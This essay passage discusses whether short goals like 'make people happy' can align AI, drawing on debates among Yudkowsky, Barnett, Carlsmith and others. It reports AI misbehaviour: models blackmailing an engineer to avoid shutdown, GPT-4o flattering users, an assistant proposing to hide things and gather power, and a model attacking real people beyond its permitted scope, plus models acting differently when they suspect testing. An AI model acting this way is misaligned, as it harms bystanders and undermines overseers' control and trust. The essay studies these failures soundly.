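The alignment researcher Alex Turner thought that the two sides were often answering different questions. He argued that fragility measures sensitivity, so it depends on which errors you consider and on what is pursuing the goal. He also gave a case in which small errors provably cause only small losses. If a goal's score for every situation is within ε of the true value, an agent that optimizes it perfectly loses at most 2ε at each step, because the score can be at most ε too high for the plan the agent chooses and at most ε too low for the best plan.

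One-line goals don't meet this condition, because their errors are largest in the extreme worlds that a strong optimizer looks for. In the table, the world with 100 units of happiness gets a perfect score under the goal but is worthless under the first rule.

An error can also look small and still be too large for Turner's guarantee to help. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward *M* when it reaches its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in a state that earns little, so its average reward is low. If the designer also rewards a means to that goal, the agent can average *M*/20 by staying at the means, which is more than it would average by pursuing the goal. The mistaken reward is small compared with *M*, but large compared with the average reward the agent can earn by doing what the designer wanted.

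The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has seen is about how far an optimizer searches. Two similar goals may rank ordinary options in much the same way, but a powerful optimizer searches a much larger space, where the best option for one goal may be no better than a random option for the other. He does not consider the argument airtight, because it does not explain when and why the rankings diverge. He notes that it also applies to people. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine, and Yudkowsky's examples imply that their ideal future would be nearly worthless. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might even consider each other's ideal futures nearly worthless. Carlsmith expects that many people would produce a future far better than one full of paperclips. If he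 is right, small differences in values are not always ruinous, though humans may have more in common with each other than with an AI.

### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Both have since suggested short goals for a superintelligent AI.

Musk described his plan in 2023, when he launched the AI company xAI. He wanted to build an AI that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible and tried to understand the universe. He argued that it would favor humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality directly, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good could easily flip into its opposite. He offered the plan as the best he could come up with.

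Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He sympathized with Musk's reluctance to fix one culture's morality in an AI forever, and thought that understanding the universe would be admirable as one of an AI's goals. But he wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. An AI that found people interesting might keep them in tanks, or make half of them suffer as a control group. Alexander guessed that it would scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run simulations that needed few resources, then lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

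The check gives similar results for curiosity. If "interesting" is measured by complexity in the information-theory sense, random noise scores higher than people do. You might patch this by counting only knowledge that humans find interesting. Alexander imagines an AI whose goal is to know the position and nature of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on the facts humans find interesting. During training it uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. Once it is powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could then be certain of every fact about what was left. We object because we value people living on and doing well, and curiosity doesn't include that value. Musk's defense of curiosity is like defending "complexity" by saying that it benefits parental love.

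These scenarios are guesses, and nobody knows what a curious superintelligence would find interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares give a less speculative reply in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. They also think xAI couldn't reliably give an AI this goal. They cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. That episode is evidence of how well developers control their systems, but it is weak evidence of what an AI that really valued truth would do.

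### Sutskever's care for sentient life

Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies should aim for an AI that robustly cares about sentient life. He argued that this might be easier to build than an AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. People feow some empathy for animals, he said, because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself. An AI might come to care about other sentient beings in a similar way. If the first few very powerful systems did, he expected things to go well for quite some time.

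Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps quadrillions of them, with humans a tiny fraction. If the aim is for humans to keep some control over the future, care for sentient life may be the wrong criterion. Sutskever agreed that it was possibly not the best one. Someone who gives AI minds the same moral weight as human ones might not share Patel's worry, but would still have to define "sentient" and "care". If "sentient" means able to feel pleasure and "care" means providing it, the most efficient way to meet the goal is again to fill the world with tiny contented minds.

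Sutskever came close to Yudkowsky's argument when he said that people might dislike what a sufficiently powerful system did if it pursued even a sensible goal like this one and nothing else. He suggested that people are different because they tire of one reward and move on to another, so perhaps developers should not build the usual kind of reward-seeking agent. He also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems, though he was unsure how to achieve it. Both ideas limit how hard an AI pursues its goal without requiring a longer description of what is good. Sutskever never claimed that his phrase was sufficient, and wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. Later in the interview he mentioned care for people and being democratic as alternatives or additions, and these are also short phrases that need the same check.

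### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. A measurable stand-in for the intended goal contributed to this failure, which OpenAI described in detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

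OpenAI trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the update as a whole had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

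OpenAI's tests had much the same weakness. The company had no specific test for flattery. A small group of users tried the new version before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought training on thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands every way it can go wrong.

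The episode supports the argument about stand-ins. People click the same button for a helpful answer and a flattering one, so training on clicks can produce either. The episode is weaker evidence about one-line goals, because OpenAI never told the model simply to please people. Approval was one signal among several, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part", and its account includes no experiment that separates the effects of each.

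The harm was also limited because OpenAI could still change the model. It finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Revisions like these keep the robot useful in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but the Outcome Pump's user had no chance to make them.

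## Whether AI that understands the words changes the argument

The Outcome Pump's user could not ask for a rescue in plain English, but anyone can now type that request into a chatbot, which will suggest calling the fire department. By training on an enormous amount of human writing, language models acquire a usable concept of happiness, including many of the qualifications that Yudkowsky's programmer struggled to list. In terms of conditional complexity, the model now has much of a human listener's knowledge. A short instruction such as "make people happy" may therefore work on it roughly as it works on a person, by pointing to a long specification it already has. The instruction would still leave out as much as before, but the omission might no longer matter.

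Whether an AI's understanding of the words changes the argument depends on three questions that people often treat as one: whether the AI knows what is meant, whether it acts on that knowledge, and whether its judgment holds up in unfamiliar cases when it is searching hard for the outcome that scores highest.

### Barnett's argument

In October 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that OpenAI's GPT-4 had shown value specification to be easier than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had suggested. He stressed that he was not claiming MIRI had thought AI would fail to understand human values. An AI could understand them perfectly and still be useless for specifying them, because it might lie or say nothing. To specify values, developers need something they can consult to judge how good a described outcome is. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to providing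 this, because its judgments were nearly as reliable as an average person's, and he expected the remaining gaps to close soon.

As evidence that MIRI had expected more trouble, Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares. Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said that the broom's goal had left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail this way. He also quoted Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, who had considered telling a young AI to adopt human values once it was smart enough to understand them. Bensinger objected that programmers would have to code that instruction too, and that the machine would contain no ghost that already knew what the programmers meant. A language model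 does supply much of that meaning.

Barnett concluded that because human values are complex, developers should have an AI learn them instead of writing them by hand. That rules out extremely naive proposals but shows little about whether alignment is hard. MIRI had also recommended learning, so the disagreement was over how hard the learning would be, and language models are evidence for Barnett's side. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early.

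### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied to this kind of argument in May 2024, in a note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to struggle to understand or predict human values. He said the essay was about how much information those values contain, which matters because developers would need to get a superintelligence to *want* what humans value.

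Earlier writing supports him on this. In 2006 he told Hibbard that a superintelligence could certainly tell a smiley face from a human face, and Soares warned in the abstract of a paper on value learning that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. But the note answers a charge that Barnett was careful not to make. If people can get reliable judgments from a model, they could use those judgments to train another system, regardless of the first model's goals.

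A participant who defended MIRI's position in the discussion of Barnett's post argued that an AI could understand human values without coming to share them, because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about chemistry will make bad predictions, and the same defect will probably hurt it in economics. An AI that cares nothing for human welfare can still predict both well. He imagined developers who want an AI to fill the universe with diamonds. Suppose it comes to want digits of pi instead, and believes that making diamonds for now will get it more of them. It behaves exactly as the developers hoped, and nothing in its training corrects it.

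Complexity then matters in a different way, because it multiplies the difficulty of giving an AI the right preferences even when the AI can easily learn what they are. An AI can work out a complicated fact, such as the state of the world economy, from fairly simple habits of good reasoning, but no comparable shortcut leads it to care about something complicated.

Another participant, writing as 1a3orn, replied that developers choose which errors training penalizes. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, a wrong preference lowers the model's score as much as a wrong fact. The corrections also become more precise as training goes on. A model that has learned not to lie loses points when it refuses to lie to Nazis, and so it learns the exception. This is a good answer for any behavior that trainers can see and judge. It does not cover the AI that makes diamonds for the sake of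 pi, since its behavior earns full marks. Nor does it cover an AI that destroys the world, since no one would be left to penalize it.

### Which values the pointer picks out

The essay's claim that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality came up again in a March 2026 LessWrong discussion of the document Anthropic uses to describe the character of its Claude models. One participant objected that the claim fails for an AI that has already read trillions of words about what people want, including how they rescue grandmothers from burning buildings. He argued that developers can point to that part of the AI's knowledge, and that natural language is the best tool for doing so. The alternative, he wrote, would be to write out roughly a gigabyte of human values by hand and get it right on the first critical try.

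A goal such as "make people happy" still depends on a whole morality, but if the AI understands the words, the person stating the goal no longer has to spell that morality out. This assumes that the AI connects the words to the right concept. "What people value", "what people say they value" and "what people would approve of if shown this answer" lead to nearly the same judgments in ordinary cases, and the thumbs-up data that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery reflected the last of these.

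Soares had made a version of this point to Barnett. He thought the hard part of specifying values is singling out something that stays good when a very powerful system optimizes it. He did not think an AI reveals what that is by answering moral dilemmas at a human level, such as what to do when a friend is in labor and your car has a flat tire. He accepted that careful people could manage it by *indirection*, telling the AI to find out what humanity would endorse instead of describing the answer. But he thought an AI told to follow its own model of a human would probably do much worse than one that deferred to careful humans, because small flaws in its model of how people reflect would compound into large differences in the conclusions they reach. He also estimated that choosing a good goal was less than a fifth of the whole problem, and that most of the rest was getting an AI to pursue any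 chosen goal.

Barnett asked for a testable example of something people could do in judging values that models could not do by 2028. Soares predicted that models trained only on text from before 1990, if asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not come up with indirection on their own. He admitted that this tests the relevant ability only tangentially, and Barnett's question deserved a better answer.

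One participant thought Barnett and MIRI meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the values people report when asked, while MIRI meant something closer to *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer. A model can learn the reported values from text, but to find the extrapolated values it might have to do new moral thinking, which the participant compared to scientific discovery and considered far beyond GPT-4. Today's models are much stronger, but that doesn't solve the problem of checking their answers, because nobody knows what people would conclude after long reflection.

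The distinction helps MIRI less than it seems to. Barnett pointed out that Yudkowsky had recommended starting with an AI that performs limited tasks, rather than one that carries out humanity's extrapolated wishes. Such an AI needs to know only roughly which side effects people would mind. Yudkowsky has written that his pessimism does not depend on ideal values, because he thinks present methods cannot reliably produce even an AI that refrains from killing everyone. If so, his case rests mainly on the difficulty of making an AI care about human values.

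### Training a model to do what's best for humanity

Anthropic ran the closest thing to a direct test of a one-line goal in 2023, on models that are now several generations old. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether a model could learn good behavior in general from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They thanked Sutskever for emphasizing the similar idea that AI should love humanity. Their method used AI judgments in place of human ones:

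1. A small model wrote two answers to each of 97,706 questions, which the researchers had designed to draw out worrying traits such as a stated desire for power.
2. A model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, chose the better answer in each pair according to the principle.
3. The researchers used these choices to train a *preference model*, which gives any answer a score.
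4. They then trained a chat assistant by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score well.

For comparison, they trained another preference model on twenty narrower principles, four for each of five worrying traits. They tested both models on nine sets of about a thousand questions. Each question offered a harmless answer and a risky one. The model trained on the general principle did almost as well as the other on some traits. It did worst on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity. There it preferred the harmless answer nearly 60 percent of the time, when guessing would have scored 50 percent. The researchers suggested this trait has less to do with what is good for humanity.

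Of the preference models tested, with 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters, only the largest seemed to learn these traits from the general principle. That fits the idea that a short phrase points to knowledge the listener must already have. The largest general model was also better at recognizing ordinary harmful answers than a model of the same size trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

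Results for the chat assistants were more mixed. Crowdworkers judged one assistant, trained on the general principle and human ratings of helpfulness, to be nearly as harmless as an assistant trained on Anthropic's usual longer list of principles. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, the first assistant typically answered that it would not deceive or harm anyone, while the assistant trained on the list suggested hiding the thing and building up power. Another assistant, trained on the general principle without the helpfulness ratings, became evasive after about 250 training steps.

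A short goal plus a large model can therefore achieve a lot, but the goal here was not quite one line. The "single" principle had nine wordings, including one about which answer was "less existentially risky for the human race". The researchers also chose questions that bore on the traits they were worried about, and gave the judging model some worked examples. The wordings, questions and examples all supplied information that the short phrase does not contain.

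The optimization was also mild. The judge compared two answers to a question, and the experiment did not search for the world that best fit the model's understanding of "best for humanity". The tests mostly measured what the assistants said, and the researchers were careful not to treat those statements as desires. They saw a "potentially huge problem" in letting the AI interpret the phrase, since its interpretation will depend on the culture, language and period of its training text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, adds that a vague principle can be less transparent than a detailed one, because people cannot easily tell how the model will interpret it until it is in use.

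### Later tests of short and long principles

Two studies from 2025 varied the length of the principles given to AI models that judge how robots should behave. In one of them, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, the instruction "Do no harm" produced the desired judgment 86.3 percent of the time. The researchers suspected that this reflected the underlying model more than the instruction, which carries very little information. They then told the model to swap its notions of good and bad, and asked it whether various actions violated the instruction. Performance fell, more so with short instructions than with long ones.

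We would expect this if a short principle depends on the model for its content. If the model's idea of harm is corrupted, "Do no harm" contains nothing else to guide it, whereas a long text still describes particular acts. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reports a similar pattern. The text with the best average across normal and adversarial conditions was 300,000 characters long. However, the paper recommends using the shortest text that performs as well, since a rule about fences may suit a factory and be useless elsewhere.

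Anthropic's more recent work focused less on how long the principles are and more on whether the model learns the reasons for them. In 2025 the company found that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced Claude's failures largely to a gap in its training. Nearly all of its safety examples were chats, which did not prepare it for tasks in which it used tools and acted on its own. An AI could therefore give decent answers about ethics and still behave badly in such tasks.

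Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the test. The rate of bad behavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, it fell to about 3 percent. Conversations in which *users* faced a dilemma and the AI advised them worked as well as the best of these datasets with a twenty-eighth as much text, but only when Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's long description of Claude's character. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 percent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about that description and stories of AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

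An example without a stated reason can be explained in more than one way, as with the photographs of tanks. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) describes a rater who compared two polite replies to a nonsense question and preferred the longer one. The shorter reply had seemed a little snarky to the rater, partly because it asked the user to rephrase the question "in English". Someone who saw only the rater's choice might guess that the rater liked the extra detail.

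These results support Barnett's argument, since they show that training can improve conduct well beyond the cases it covers. But they also show that the model's existing knowledge was not enough to produce good conduct, because Sonnet 4 could have explained what is wrong with blackmail before this training. Anthropic also measured the improvement on scenarios it designed itself, in which the AI chose among a few obvious courses of action.

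### Why developers write long documents

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI relies on one sentence to say how its models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a long document, used in training, that describes the values and behavior Anthropic intends for Claude. Joe Carlsmith, one of its two lead authors, also wrote the essay on fragility discussed earlier, and several Claude models are listed as contributors. According to Zac and Drake, in *Claude's new constitution*, it is more than twice as long as the "soul document" from which it grew. Claude's original constitution was a list of explicit principles and guardrails, as Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) notes, while the new one relies more on judgment about the situation and explains its reasons. *C3AI* (2025) offers some evidence for that choice, finding that small models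 fine-tuned on written principles applied them rigidly where people would adapt them.

OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, is also long but structured differently. It ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on OpenAI's models, and users, and it separates rules that nobody may override from defaults that people can change. Many of its rules come with sample conversations showing better and worse replies.

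The length of these documents is weak evidence that human values are complex. Much of the text covers company policy, the handling of conflicting instructions and questions on which people disagree, and a developer might spell these out even if goodness had a one-line definition. The documents are also very short by the standards of Yudkowsky's argument. They use words such as "honest" and "harm" without defining them in terms a machine could measure, because the model has already learned roughly what the words mean. Their length reflects what developers think they must add to that learning, which is closer to conditional complexity than to the complexity of human values. The length does show that developers have not found a single sentence sufficient in practice.

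Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical judgments for now, because training may have left it with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Anthropic therefore does not assume it is safe to rely on Claude's understanding of "good" alone.

### When a model judges an act harmful and does it anyway

A recent incident shows how much a model's actions can differ from its judgment. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model took unauthorized action against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting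 incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They took the summary of earlier work that the model had just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the target. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When left to carry on, it still attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

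An explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, but information from which the model could infer that the attack was wrong stopped none. This weakens the hope that a short goal will make a model apply everything it has learned about right and wrong. Six of the seven models in this part of the study, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people.

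This is only partly a case of knowing without caring, however. While working on the task, Mythos 5 often reasoned on poor grounds that the target was simulated. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favored that conclusion, a pattern they describe as consistent with motivated reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm. The size of the gap also depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. They suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, much as Kutasov and colleagues found with chats and tools.

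Of the seven models, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. But its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that suspect this generally hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement, so it is unclear how the model would act if it believed nobody was checking.
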